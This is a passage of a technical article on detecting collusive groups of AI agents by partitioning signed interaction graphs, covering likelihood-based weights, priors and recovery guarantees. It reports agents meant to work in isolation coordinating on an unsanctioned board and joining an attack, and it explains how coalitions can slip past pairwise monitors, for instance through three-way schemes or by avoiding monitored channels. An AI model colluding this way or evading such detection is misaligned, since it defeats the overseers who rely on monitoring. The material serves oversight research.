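# Detecting Collusive Groups of AI Agents by Partitioning Signed Interaction Graphs

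## Agents, coalitions and signed interaction data

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task by taking actions such as sending messages, running code or placing bids. When many agents share a market, a codebase or a message board, some may start working together in ways that nobody authorised. To look for such groups, an analyst can give each pair of agents a signed weight, which is a number that is positive if the record suggests the two act together and negative if it suggests they do not. The analyst then searches for the division of all the agents into groups that makes the total weight of the pairs within groups as large as possible.

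Collusion is coordination by a subset of agents toward an aim that the system's operator or rules do not allow. Other definitions are narrower. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the term has no universal definition but generally refers to secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) makes secrecy part of the definition. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) omits secrecy and describes collusion as a coordinated deviation from rules or norms that brings an advantage at the expense of others. The broader definition suits interaction records, which show what agents did but only sometimes whether they meant to hide it. It covers both explicit collusion, which relies on communication, and tacit collusion, in which agents coordinate by observing one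 another. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition in its audits of language-model agents.

People have long colluded in markets, but groups of AI agents bring the problem to new settings and a new scale. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A group of 1,200 agents contains 719,400 pairs, too many for a person to inspect one at a time. Collusion could also undermine several proposals for keeping advanced AI safe that have one model check or argue against another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that such schemes depend on the models not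 cooperating.

### The weighted graph game

In cooperative game theory, a coalition is any set of agents that form one group, whether or not they collude. A coalition structure, or partition, divides all the agents into coalitions that do not overlap, and an agent on its own counts as a coalition of one. Coalition structure generation is the task of finding the partition with the highest total value, and it began as a design problem. *Coalition Structure Generation*, a 2015 survey by Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues, describes it as the problem of how agents can divide themselves into groups to perform better. For example, sensors might team up to watch an area, or buyers to get a bulk discount. In detection, any groups already exist, and the analyst wants the partition that best fits the traces they have left.

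Comparing partitions requires a value for every possible coalition, and there are 2ⁿ − 1 of those for n agents, more than a million when n is 20. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, studied a game that needs no such list. Each agent is a point in a graph, each pair {i, j} has a weight w(i,j), and the value of a coalition C is the sum of the weights between its members:

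v(C) = Σ w(i,j), over all pairs {i, j} inside C.

Twenty agents then need only 190 numbers. Deng and Papadimitriou pictured cities sharing the income from a highway network, where a group of cities can count on the income from the roads between its members. They studied how to split this income fairly, not which partition is best.

Bachrach, Kohli and colleagues (2011), in *Optimal Coalition Structures in Cooperative Graph Games*, did ask. For a partition P into coalitions C₁, …, Cₖ the total value is

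V(P) = v(C₁) + v(C₂) + … + v(Cₖ),

and the optimal partition is the one that makes V(P) as large as possible. In their setting a positive weight means that two agents work well together, and a negative weight means that a team containing both is worse off for it. In detection the weights stand for evidence and no longer for income, though the arithmetic stays the same. Bachrach and colleagues also observe that V(P) matches, up to an additive constant, the objective of correlation clustering, a well-studied problem in data analysis, and they prove that finding the optimal partition is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

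Under this definition, a lone agent has a value of zero because its coalition contains no pairs. No coalition in an optimal partition can therefore have a negative value, since splitting it into single agents would raise the total. The analyst also does not need to specify the number of groups in advance, because the positive and negative weights determine it.

Bachrach and colleagues note that a weighted graph, though compact, cannot represent every game. If three agents coordinate in a way that is visible only across all three, no pair's weight will show it. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) acknowledge the same limitation in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, where their pairwise method measures how strongly the internal states of two agents depend on each other.

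### Six agents by hand

In this example, six agents, A to F, have pair weights AB = +3, AC = +2, CD = +1 and DE = +2, and each of the other eleven pairs has weight −1. Some of the possible partitions compare as follows.

| Partition | Weights inside the groups | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All six together | 8 − 11 | −3 |
| Everyone alone | none | 0 |
| {A,B,C,D,E}, {F} | 8 − 6 | 2 |
| {A,B}, {C,D}, {E}, {F} | 3 + 1 | 4 |
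| {A,B}, {C}, {D,E}, {F} | 3 + 2 | 5 |
| {A,B}, {C,D,E}, {F} | 3 + (1 + 2 − 1) | 5 |
| {A,B,C}, {D,E}, {F} | (3 + 2 − 1) + 2 | 6 |

The last row is the optimal partition. If a group can be divided into two parts with no positive weight between them, every pair across the divide has weight −1, so splitting the group raises the total. In an optimal partition, positive weights must therefore link the members of each group. The positive weights here form a single chain, B–A–C–D–E, that does not include F. So F stands alone, and every other group is an unbroken stretch of the chain. Keeping or cutting each of the chain's four links gives 16 partitions to check. The highest value among them is 6, and only {A,B,C}, {D,E}, {F} reaches it.

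B and C end up together because of A, although the weight between them is negative. Including C in a group with A and B adds 2 from AC and subtracts 1 from BC, a net gain of 1. The gain is small, and if BC were −3, the total would be higher with C left out. In a real system, the sum would be the same whether A was a ringleader dealing with two accomplices who avoid each other or a popular agent with two unrelated partners.

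The partition also cuts the positive weight between C and D. Moving C to the group with D and E would lower the total to 5, and moving D to the group with A, B and C would lower it to 3. BC and CD are both disagreements, meaning a negative weight kept inside a group or a positive weight cut between groups. Few real data sets can be partitioned without any disagreements.

*Signed Graph Games* (Skibski, Suzuki and colleagues, 2020) treats a coalition as feasible only if positive links connect all its members and no two members have a negative link. That rule would exclude {A,B,C}, and the best remaining partition would be {A,B}, {C}, {D,E}, {F}, worth 5. A strict ban makes sense for political parties that refuse to govern together, but it is less suitable for noisy evidence because one misread pair could break up a true group. The weighted graph game instead lets strong evidence outweigh weak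 evidence.

Six agents have 203 possible partitions, few enough to list by hand without the argument about the chain, but listing them all quickly becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. The number of partitions of n agents is the Bell number Bₙ, which is 115,975 for 10 agents and about 5.2 × 10¹³ for 20. A computer that scored a billion partitions a second would need about 14 hours for 20 agents. The number grows this fast because, for every partition of the existing agents, a new agent can join any group or start its own.

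### Where the weights come from

The weights can come from almost any record of interactions between agents, such as joint actions, matching votes, trades, messages, or rewards that rise and fall together. Different records can give conflicting weights for the same pair. Nakamura and colleagues score messages and actions separately because agents sometimes plan in their messages to collude but do not follow through. *Learning Coalition Structures with Games* (Xu, Ling and Fang, 2023) uses payoffs instead, placing agents in games designed so that two agents who secretly pool their rewards will choose differently from two who do not.

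Raw interaction data is rarely signed. Message counts are never negative, and neither is mutual information, which Berg and colleagues use to measure how much one agent's internal state reveals about another's. If these numbers were used directly as weights in a weighted graph game, putting all the agents in one group would be optimal, because merging groups could never lower the total. To get signed weights, the analyst has to subtract a baseline, the level expected from two unconnected agents. For example, if unconnected agents vote alike in 60 out of 100 ballots, a pair that agrees in 80 gets a weight of +20, and a pair that agrees in 45 gets −15.

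Changing that baseline can change the groups even when the agents' behaviour stays the same. In the six-agent example, raising it by one unit lowers every weight by 1 and removes C from the first group, leaving {A,B}, {C}, {D,E}, {F}. Lowering it by one unit merges A to E into a single group, and the total is then the same wherever F is placed. A good baseline also has to allow for ordinary reasons to act alike. *Detecting Cartels* (Harrington, 2004) describes a method for doing this in auctions, due to Bajari and Ye. It predicts each firm's bids for road-maintenance contracts from public facts such as the firm's distance from the site and its spare capacity, then tests whether the unexplained parts of two firms' bids move together. The prediction accounts for the fact that two firms might both bid low simply because they are near the same site.

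Together, the method and a companion test of whether firms respond alike to the same facts identified two candidate cartels: firms 2 and 4, and firms 2 and 5. A partition cannot keep both as separate groups because it places each firm in only one group. It must either put all three firms together, although the tests raised no suspicion about firms 4 and 5 as a pair, or drop one of the two findings. Rahwan and colleagues mention models in which an agent can belong to several coalitions at once, but the usual form of coalition structure generation excludes them.

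### Three separate questions

An overseer of many agents wants to know whether any are colluding, which agents belong together, and whether a given grouping is illegitimate. The optimal partition directly shows only which agents belong together.

The search returns a partition whatever the weights are, so its result cannot establish that anyone is colluding. One positive pair is enough to produce a group, because putting those two agents together and leaving everyone else alone gives a total above zero. Suppose there are twenty honest agents, with 190 pairs between them, and 5 per cent of the weights come out positive by accident. That makes nine or ten positive pairs on average, and the optimal partition will contain at least one meaningless group. To decide whether to raise an alarm, the analyst needs a null model, which describes what the data would look like if nobody colluded, and must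 check whether the total is higher than that model would plausibly produce.

The partition also does not show whether a group is doing anything wrong. Agents D and E in the example may be colluding, or their operator may have assigned them to the same job. The weight between them is +2 in both cases. Xu and colleagues mention ride-hailing drivers who log off simultaneously to force up the fare, and in the same passage call coalitions crucial to the working of real societies. Idowu and colleagues use the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of telling beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion, and list it among the open challenges for AI systems. D and E may not even be cooperating. Berg and colleagues warn that agents can produce similar outputs because they share training data, prompts, surroundings or reward pressures, and many deployed agents are copies of one model. Telling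 these cases apart requires information that is not in the graph, such as the agents' assignments, the rules in force and the content of the messages.

Cartel enforcement has long separated screening, verification and prosecution. Harrington describes screening as picking out markets that look suspicious, verification as trying to rule out competition as the explanation, and prosecution as the stage where the evidence has to persuade a court. He adds that in American law, economic evidence does not usually prove guilt without some sign of actual coordination. Partitioning a signed graph is a form of screening, which an investigator can use to decide to look at A, B and C before F.

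Xu and colleagues point out that earlier detectors looked for a single coalition, whereas their own method aims to recover the entire coalition structure. An investigator who cares only about A, B and C is little affected if a method wrongly puts F with D and E, but the same answer fails under exact recovery, which requires every agent to be placed in its true coalition.

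## When the highest-value partition is the most probable grouping

Coalition structure generation was designed to find the groups that would do best together, which are not always the groups that exist. Two bidding agents that would profit from rigging an auction may both bid honestly, and two that do rig it may do so badly that they lose money. Weights that measure how well agents work together, like those of Bachrach and colleagues, would be positive for the honest pair and negative for the colluding pair, the reverse of what a detector needs. Estimating these weights more accurately would not help. In *Sparse Probabilistic Coalition Structure Generation*, Majumdar (2026) estimates coalition values from noisy records of repeated episodes instead of assuming that a planner knows them, but still seeks the partition with the highest expected welfare.

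Detection needs weights that measure evidence instead, and probability theory determines what they should be.

### Log ratios as weights

Bagon and Galun (2011), in *Optimizing Large Scale Correlation Clustering*, give the derivation. Suppose the analyst observes one signal s(i,j) for each pair of agents, such as a score for how closely their bids track each other. Signals from pairs in the same coalition follow a distribution with density f_in, and signals from all other pairs follow one with density f_out. Suppose also that, given the true grouping, the signals are independent of one another. The likelihood of a partition P, meaning the probability of the whole record if P were the true grouping, is then a product with one factor per pair:

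L(P) = Π f_in(s(i,j)) over pairs inside groups × Π f_out(s(i,j)) over pairs in different groups.

Now divide by the product of f_out over all pairs. That number is the same for every partition, so the division does not change which partition comes out best. The factors for pairs in different groups cancel, and each pair inside a group keeps the ratio f_in/f_out. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

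log L(P) = constant + Σ log[ f_in(s(i,j)) / f_out(s(i,j)) ], over all pairs inside groups.

The sum is the value V(P) of a weighted graph game whose weights are these log ratios. A weight is positive when the signal is more common inside coalitions than between them. The optimal partition is therefore the maximum-likelihood partition, the one under which the observed signals are most probable. *Clustering on the Edge* (2016) makes the same reduction, using the sign of the log ratio as the sign of each link and its size as the penalty for misplacing the pair.

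In the simplest case, the signal is just a plus or minus, which has the wrong sign with probability q, the sign error rate. A plus appears with probability 1 − q inside a coalition and q between coalitions, so its weight is log((1 − q)/q). A minus has the same weight with the sign reversed. In natural logarithms, the size of the weight is 2.20 when q is 0.1, 1.39 when q is 0.2 and 0.41 when q is 0.4. Because all the weights have the same size, replacing them with +1 and −1 leaves the optimal partition unchanged, so the analyst only needs to know that q is below one half.

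The assumption most likely to fail is that errors in different pairs are independent. The signals for AB and AC both depend on agent A's record, so a logging fault that garbles it may turn nine of A's pairs positive at once. At q = 0.2, the model treats these as nine independent errors and gives them a probability of about one in two million, even though a single fault caused them all. Agents that run on the same underlying model can create this kind of dependence across the whole graph.

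### Unequal errors, repeated observations and missing pairs

Many detectors miss more than they falsely flag. *Correlation Clustering with Asymmetric Classification Errors* (Jafarov, Kalhan and colleagues, 2021) considers a classifier that finds evidence of similarity for 30 per cent of the pairs that belong together and 10 per cent of the pairs that do not. Finding evidence has weight log(0.3/0.1) = 1.10, and finding none has weight log(0.7/0.9) = −0.25, so one pair with evidence outweighs four without it.

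The choice of weights can decide whether the optimal partition keeps a real coalition together. Ten colluding agents form 45 pairs, of which such a classifier would flag 13 or 14. If each flagged pair counted +1 and each unflagged pair −1, the coalition would have a value of about −18, and the optimal partition would break it up. With the log ratios, its value is about +7. Jafarov and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in software that tracks people through video. A mismatch between two images is strong evidence that they show different people, while a match may only mean that the software found no difference, so the negative weights should be larger in magnitude.

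When observations of the same pair are independent, their likelihoods multiply, so their log ratios add. At error rate q, a pair with eight plus signs and three minus signs has a weight of 5 log((1 − q)/q). In the earlier ballot example, unconnected agents voted alike in 60 out of 100 ballots, and the weight was the number of agreements minus this baseline of 60. If colluding agents vote alike in 80, each agreement adds log(0.8/0.6) = 0.29 to the weight, and each split vote adds log(0.2/0.4) = −0.69.

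| Agreements in 100 ballots | Agreements minus 60 | Sum of log ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | −15 | −25.2 |
| 60 | 0 | −10.5 |
| 65 | +5 | −5.6 |
| 71 | +11 | +0.3 |
| 80 | +20 | +9.2 |

Subtracting the honest average from a pair's agreement count sets the zero point for weights too low. The weight should be zero between the honest and colluding averages, here at about 71 agreements. A pair that agrees 65 times is slightly above the honest average but much closer to it than to the colluding average, so its weight should be negative. The sum also assumes that each ballot is an independent observation, so it would wrongly count ten forwarded copies of one message as ten pieces of evidence.

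A pair with no observations contributes no factor to the likelihood, so its weight is zero. Bagon and Galun handle missing entries this way. The two agents can still end up in the same group because of their links to others. A zero weight is correct only if the observations are missing for reasons unrelated to collusion. If colluding agents avoid a monitored channel, the lack of observations is also evidence and needs its own log ratio.

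### When collusion is rare

The maximum-likelihood partition takes no account of how common collusion is. By Bayes' rule, the most probable partition maximises L(P) multiplied by the prior, the probability of P before any data come in. Bagon and Galun point out that the two partitions are the same if every partition has the same prior probability.

Giving every partition equal prior probability heavily favours certain numbers of groups, though it sounds neutral. Of the 203 partitions of six agents, 90 have exactly three groups and only one puts each agent in its own group. For 20 agents, this prior gives "nobody is colluding" a probability of one in 52 trillion. An overseer who expects most agents to be honest would use a different prior.

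Even the most probable partition may not be very probable. In the six-agent example, if the weights are log ratios and all partitions have equal prior probability, the probability of each partition is proportional to e^V(P). The optimal partition {A,B,C}, {D,E}, {F} then has a probability of 29 per cent, and the two runners-up have about 10 per cent each. The total probability of the partitions that put A and B together is 85 per cent, but for A and C it is only 54 per cent. An investigator could act on the grouping of A and B with much more confidence than on the partition as a whole.

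A simple way to account for the rarity of collusion is to start each pair's score at its prior log-odds. If 1 per cent of pairs collude, the prior log-odds are log(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6. At q = 0.2, each plus sign adds 1.39 and each minus sign subtracts the same amount.

| Plus signs minus minus signs | Log-odds | Probability that the pair colludes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.60 | 1% |
| 1 | −3.21 | 4% |
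| 2 | −1.82 | 14% |
| 3 | −0.44 | 39% |
| 4 | +0.95 | 72% |

A pair therefore needs four more plus signs than minus signs before collusion becomes the better explanation. With a sign error rate of 0.1 it would need three more, and with 0.4 it would need twelve more.

This calculation is exact for a pair considered alone but only approximate for a whole partition. If A belongs with B, and B with C, then A must belong with C, yet the pairwise prior subtracts 4.6 for each of the three pairs as though they were independent. Adding a tenth member to a group of nine therefore multiplies the prior probability by (1/99)⁹, roughly one in 10¹⁸, which makes little sense if colluding agents tend to work in teams of ten.

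The error can hide an obvious coalition. Suppose that ten agents out of 100 collude, that the analyst has one sign per pair at q = 0.2, and that all 45 signs within the coalition are positive. The signs contribute 45 × 1.39 = 62, but the pairwise prior subtracts 207, so the optimal partition leaves all ten agents ungrouped. Suppose instead that the analyst starts with a 1 per cent chance that some team of ten is colluding, with every possible team equally likely. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ such teams, so the prior log-odds for this one are about −35, which the 62 from the signs easily outweighs. No set of pair weights can reproduce this prior, because it depends on the size of the group and cannot be written as a sum over pairs.

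*The Erdős-Rényi Random Graph Conditioned on Every Component Being a Clique* (2024) studies the prior over partitions that a pairwise prior implies. The construction links each pair at random with a fixed probability and keeps only the outcomes in which every connected group is fully linked. Discarding the other outcomes changes the share of pairs that belong together. With 1,000 agents and a linking probability of 1 per cent, almost all the remaining groups are pairs or single agents. Since 1,000 agents can form at most 500 separate pairs out of 499,500 possible ones, the share drops below about 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the intended figure.

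### Choosing the zero point

Modularity, a widely used score for dividing networks into communities, counts the links inside groups and subtracts a multiple of the number expected by chance. That multiple is the resolution parameter. *The Erdős-Rényi Random Graph Conditioned on Every Component Being a Clique* also proves that, for a network with one link probability inside groups and another between them, choosing a resolution parameter amounts to choosing the pairwise prior. An analyst who moves the zero point to get more sensible-looking groups therefore changes the assumed rate of collusion, even if unintentionally.

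Raw rewards and cooperation counts have no such justification as weights unless they happen to be proportional to the log ratio. One favourable case is a score that follows a bell curve with the same spread σ for colluding and honest pairs, and with means μ_in and μ_out. The log ratio is then

w = (μ_in − μ_out)/σ² × (s − (μ_in + μ_out)/2).

The raw score works here once the analyst has subtracted the midpoint between the two means. If honest pairs average 0, colluding pairs average 2 and the standard deviation is 1, the zero is at 1. A 1 per cent prior probability that a pair is colluding moves the zero to 3.3, above the average score of colluding pairs. This adjustment is rarely enough for message counts and trading profits. Used as raw weights, 500 messages count a hundred times as much as five, though they are not a hundred times as much evidence. A single weight of +500 would justify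 merging two groups even if 499 other pairs between them had weights of −1.

A trained model can supply the weights instead. *Correlation Clustering of Bird Sounds* (2023) uses a model to estimate the log-odds that each pair of recordings belongs together, then uses these log-odds as weights to find the most probable partition. A detector trained on labelled pairs of agents could work in the same way. However, its log-odds would reflect the rate of collusion in the training data. If half of the training pairs colluded but only 1 per cent of real pairs do, the analyst would have to subtract 4.6 from every weight, and this correction has the drawbacks of a pairwise prior.

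Grötschel and Wakabayashi (1989), in *A Cutting Plane Algorithm for a Clustering Problem*, show how a poorly chosen zero point for the weights can lead to an unhelpful partition. They compare objects on a list of characteristics, and the weight of a pair is the number of characteristics on which the two match minus the number on which they differ. The weight is therefore zero when two objects match on half the list, which is the correct zero point if related objects match on each characteristic exactly as often as unrelated ones differ. One of their data sets records which of 25 types of employee each of 137 West German companies needed. The optimal partition had a value of 81,802, close to the upper limit of 82,625 set by the sum of the positive weights, but it had only two groups and Grötschel and Wakabayashi called it "not interesting". A likely reason is that two companies counted as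 matching on programmers when neither needed any, so the weights treated companies as similar because of employees they both didn't need.

*Community detection in networks* (2016) shows that the right resolution parameter follows from the rates of links inside and between groups, so an analyst who knows those rates can calculate it. This result assumes that all groups share the same rates. *On community structure in complex networks* (2019) notes that no single value may be adequate when the rates differ. In the ballot example, setting the zero at 71 would split up a cautious coalition whose members vote alike 65 times out of 100. Lowering the zero to keep the coalition together would also turn more honest pairs positive.

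### Value, disagreements and structural balance

The value of a partition can also be read as a count of its errors. Let W⁺ be the sum of all the positive weights in the graph, and let D(P) be the total size of the disagreements in partition P. Each positive weight lies either inside a group or between two groups, so the positive weights inside groups add up to W⁺ minus those that P cuts. Subtracting the sizes of the negative weights inside groups then gives the value:

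V(P) = W⁺ − (positive weights cut) − (sizes of negative weights kept inside) = W⁺ − D(P).

W⁺ is the same for every partition, so the partition with the highest value also has the smallest total disagreement. In the six-agent example, the positive weights add up to 3 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 8. The two disagreements in the optimal partition, BC and CD, each have size 1, so its value is 8 − 2 = 6, as before.

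The equivalence holds for the best partition but not for nearly optimal ones. When agreements are counted, the optimal partition scores 17 and the partition that leaves every agent alone scores 11, about two thirds as much, even though the second partition has a value of zero. Bachrach and colleagues note that, for this reason, guarantees for approximate methods do not carry over from correlation clustering to the weighted graph game.

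The study of disagreements began in social psychology. Fritz Heider proposed that people feel tension when their likes and dislikes do not fit together, as when someone dislikes a friend's friend. In *Structural Balance*, Cartwright and Harary (1956) expressed this idea in terms of graphs with positive and negative links. They called a graph balanced if every cycle (a closed loop of links) contains an even number of negative links, and reported a theorem that a graph is balanced exactly when its points can be divided into two camps, with only positive links within each camp and only negative links between them.

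Cartwright and Harary also insisted on distinguishing a negative link from no link, which here means distinguishing a negative weight from a missing pair. They reanalyzed an experiment by Jordan in which people rated the unpleasantness of 64 imagined situations. Jordan had treated "no sort of bond" as a negative relation, and balanced situations averaged 46 while unbalanced ones averaged 57. When Cartwright and Harary treated it as a missing link, the averages became 39 and 66, and situations that no longer contained a cycle averaged 51. They acknowledged that the data did not allow a strict test, but the larger gap supports the distinction.

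Detection needs to allow more than two groups. Three agents with negative links to one another form an unbalanced cycle, although the natural reading is that none of them works with the others. James Davis removed the two-group limit in 1967. As Gottstein, Parsaei-Majd and Zaslavsky (2024) recount in *Weakly Negative Circles Versus Best Clustering in Signed Graphs*, he proved that a partition into any number of groups can satisfy every link if and only if no cycle has exactly one negative link. In such a cycle, the positive links would require all the agents to be in the same group, while the negative link would require two of them to be in different groups.

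Each cycle of this kind must contain at least one disagreement, so cycles that share no link give a lower bound on the total. In the six-agent example, A–B–C has the single negative link BC, and C–D–E has the single negative link CE. These two cycles share no link and every weight has a size of at least 1, so the disagreements in any partition must total at least 2. This proves that the value of 6 is optimal without listing the partitions. Gottstein and colleagues warn that the bound is rarely this tight. Their counterexample has four points, all linked to each other, with two negative links that share no point. Any two of its four triangles share a link, so the bound is one, but every partition has at least two disagreements.

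Davis's theorem gives the condition for a perfect partition, but real records require finding the best imperfect one. Grötschel and Wakabayashi studied this problem in operations research under the name clique partitioning. They formulated an integer program to find the single partition that disagrees least with several conflicting classifications of the same objects. One of their applications was an early search for voting blocs, using the votes of 54 countries on three United Nations motions in 1968. Bansal, Blum and Chawla introduced correlation clustering to computer science in 2004, and Gottstein and colleagues describe it as the problem that remains when a graph fails Davis's condition.

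### Collusion that pair weights and partitions miss

When an agent colludes with two separate groups, like the road contractor suspected alongside two different firms, the partition may assign it to one of them arbitrarily. Suppose a broker colludes with two separate rings of four agents each, every colluding pair has weight +1, and every pair with one agent from each ring has weight −1. Merging the rings would gain four positive pairs but add 16 negative ones, so the optimal partition keeps the rings apart and puts the broker in one of them. Both placements have the same value, so which ring appears to include the broker depends on how the solver breaks the tie.

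One-sided help also disappears if the analyst adds the scores for the two directions. An agent may repeatedly drop out of auctions so that another can win, and get nothing in return. If help in one direction scores +4 and hostility in the other scores −4, the sum is zero, the same weight as for a pair that never met. Cartwright and Harary kept the directions separate by using directed links, and counted a pair with opposite signs as unbalanced. In the likelihood approach, the analyst can treat both directions as one signal and estimate how often that combination occurs inside and outside coalitions. One-sided help can then count as evidence of collusion, but the partition will not show who is helping whom.

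Even a simple scheme among three agents can be undetectable when they are examined in pairs. Suppose that each agent chooses 0 or 1, and that the three coordinate so that the number of 1s is always even. The possible outcomes are 000, 011, 101 and 110. If these occur equally often, any two agents show all four combinations of choices equally often, just as independent agents would. Every log ratio is therefore zero, however long the record, although the three choices together reveal the scheme. Majumdar's model can represent such effects because it assigns an unknown contribution to each candidate coalition and estimates these contributions from total payoffs. Majumdar proves that the method can find K contributing coalitions among m candidates using a number of episodes that grows with K log m, provided that the contributions are large enough and different coalitions are not active in nearly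 the same episodes. However, the number of candidates grows quickly, since a hundred agents form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. The method can also detect a scheme only if it changes the total payoff.

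## How much noise the method can tolerate

With log-ratio weights, the optimal partition is the one under which the record is most probable, but it can still be wrong. How often it is wrong depends on the sign error rate q, the number of agents, the coalition sizes and the share of pairs the analyst observes. Theorists study this with planted coalitions. They fix a true partition, give each pair inside a coalition a plus sign and every other pair a minus sign, and flip each sign independently with probability q. They then ask when an algorithm can recover the true partition from the noisy signs.

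### Small coalitions

If an agent has at least as many negative links as positive ones to the rest of its coalition, removing it does not lower the total value, so there is no evidence for keeping it there. In a three-agent coalition, each member has only two such links, and both must be positive. At q = 0.2, the chance that at least one is negative is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. In an eleven-agent coalition, each member has ten links, and at least five must be wrong before it loses its positive balance, which happens with probability 0.033.

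One wrong sign lowers the value of a three-agent coalition from 3 to 1, which is no better than grouping one positive pair and leaving the third agent alone. All three signs are right only 51 per cent of the time. Honest agents can also be mistaken for members. If the coalition sits among 47 honest agents, about five of them will look like members because they have false plus signs to at least two of the three. An eleven-agent coalition is less prone to this error because an outsider needs six false plus signs to look like a member. Among 39 honest agents, the expected number who get them is 0.45.

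The analyst can reduce q by observing each pair several times and taking the majority sign. With q = 0.2 and three independent observations, the majority is wrong only if at least two observations are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

| Observations per pair | Error rate of the majority sign | Member of 3 lacks a positive balance | Member of 11 lacks a positive balance |
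|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.36 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.11 | 0.0001 |
| 9 | 0.020 | 0.04 | below 0.00001 |

A three-agent coalition needs about nine independent observations per pair to become as secure as an eleven-agent coalition with one.

### Guarantees for the whole partition

Joachims and Hopcroft (2005), in *Error Bounds for Correlation Clustering*, proved a guarantee for the optimal partition that assumes nothing about the number or sizes of the groups. They measured error as the share of pairs that a partition misclassifies, either by joining agents who belong apart or by separating agents who belong together. A wrong partition can beat the true one only if at least half the signs on which the two differ are wrong, and this becomes very unlikely as the number of differing pairs grows. Joachims and Hopcroft bounded that probability for one wrong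 partition and multiplied it by n!, which exceeds the number of possible partitions. Their version treats the two directions of a pair as separate observations. With a single sign per pair, the result becomes

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ exp[ n ln n − ε n(n−1)(1−2q)²/4 ].

The negative term grows roughly with n², while the positive term grows only with n ln n, so for any fixed q below one half, the guaranteed error shrinks as the population grows. In the paper's example, 3,000 objects form three groups of 1,000, and the weights are as noisy as signs with q = 0.25. With 95 per cent confidence, the optimal partition misplaces at most 215 objects.

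The guarantee is much weaker when most agents are honest. For 1,200 agents at q = 0.2, it limits the error to 6.6 per cent of pairs. A coalition of 300 agents contains 6.2 per cent of the pairs, so a partition could miss it entirely and stay within the limit. For 50 agents the limit is 90 per cent, which is too high to be useful.

A sharper result is available to an analyst who knows more about the groups. Jog and Loh (2015), in *Information-theoretic bounds for exact recovery in weighted stochastic block models*, studied networks in which every group has the same size m and the distribution of a pair's weight depends only on whether the two agents share a group. They measured how easily the two distributions can be told apart with a quantity I, the Rényi divergence of order one half, which for random sign errors is

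I = −ln[4q(1−q)].

This is 1.02 at q = 0.1, 0.45 at q = 0.2 and 0.04 at q = 0.4. For two groups of 25 at q = 0.2, their bound puts the chance that maximum likelihood misplaces even one agent below three in a million. The general bound was useless for the same number of agents and the same noise. Their bound is tighter because it compares the truth only with other equal divisions into two groups, and counts the many near misses separately from the few large errors. For two groups of ten, their bound rises to 0.27.

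As the groups grow, maximum likelihood recovers them exactly with probability approaching 1 if mI stays above ln m by a constant factor. Solving mI = ln m gives rough limits on the noise q of about 0.33 for groups of 25, 0.39 for groups of 100 and 0.46 for groups of 1,000. Jog and Loh also proved that, when links of every kind are rare, every method fails below this threshold with a probability that does not approach 0.

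A single coalition among unconnected agents is harder to recover than two coalitions that divide the population between them. *Exact recovery in Gaussian weighted stochastic block model and planted dense subgraphs* (2024) compares the two cases for normally distributed weights, using a signal-to-noise ratio scaled so that two equal groups become recoverable at 1. *Minimax Quantile Bounds via Information Measures* (2026) gives the same threshold. For one hidden group containing half the agents, the 2024 paper proves that no method succeeds below 1.5 and that a standard fast method succeeds above 2. The single group is harder to recover because the agents outside it form no group of their own, so only an agent's links to the hidden group help place it, whereas with two groups its links to both do.

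### Coalitions surrounded by honest agents

*Approximation Schemes for Inferring Rankings and Clusterings from Pairwise Data* (Schudy, 2012) presents results on noisy correlation clustering that Schudy and Claire Mathieu published in 2010. Their model selects each pair of agents for corruption with probability q, then lets an adversary choose the sign of every selected pair. Their algorithm solves a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem whose solving time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of agents, n. The program gives each pair a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no answer on whether the two agents share a group. If q is at most 1/3 and every group has at least c√n members, for some constant c, the solution is the true partition with high probability.

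The condition applies to every group, and an honest agent who works alone is a group of one. The theorem therefore does not cover a population of mostly honest agents with a few coalitions, which is the usual case in detection. Schudy left open how the program behaves when some groups are large and others small. *Gap-Free Clustering* (2023) answers much of that question with a semidefinite method that provably recovers the large groups regardless of the other groups' sizes. *Exact Clustering of Weighted Graphs via Semidefinite Programming* (2016) also allows a moderate number of agents who belong to no group.

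Mathieu and Schudy's algorithm also finds a partition with close to the minimum number of disagreements, even when the groups are small, provided that q is at most 1/2 − n^(−1/3), or about 0.41 for 1,200 agents. Schudy warns that a nearly optimal partition does not guarantee correct groups. At q = 0.2, 1,200 agents have about 144,000 wrong signs. Splitting a ten-agent coalition into single agents adds at most 45 disagreements, or 0.03 per cent of that number, so a partition can miss the coalition and still be close to optimal.

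Algorithms can recover much smaller coalitions when errors are rare. Mathieu and Schudy proved that if q is at most n^(−δ)/60 for some δ > 0, an algorithm can recover every coalition with at least 3,150/δ members. This minimum no longer depends on n, and the algorithm certifies that these coalitions belong to every optimal partition. The constants make the result theoretical, since at δ = 1/3 the minimum is 9,450 agents and Schudy calls the running time impractical. *Exact Clustering of Weighted Graphs via Semidefinite Programming* reaches a similar conclusion for weighted graphs. If the weights between groups tend to zero as the population grows, groups whose size is only a power of ln n can be recoverable. Reducing false links between honest agents therefore helps an analyst a great deal in finding small coalitions.

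### Unobserved pairs

Few monitors see every pair of agents interact. Chen, Jalali and colleagues (2011), in *Clustering Partially Observed Graphs via Convex Optimization*, assumed that the analyst observes each pair with probability s, independently of everything else. They proved that their algorithm recovers the true partition with high probability if

s(1−2q)² ≥ C n (ln n)²/K²,

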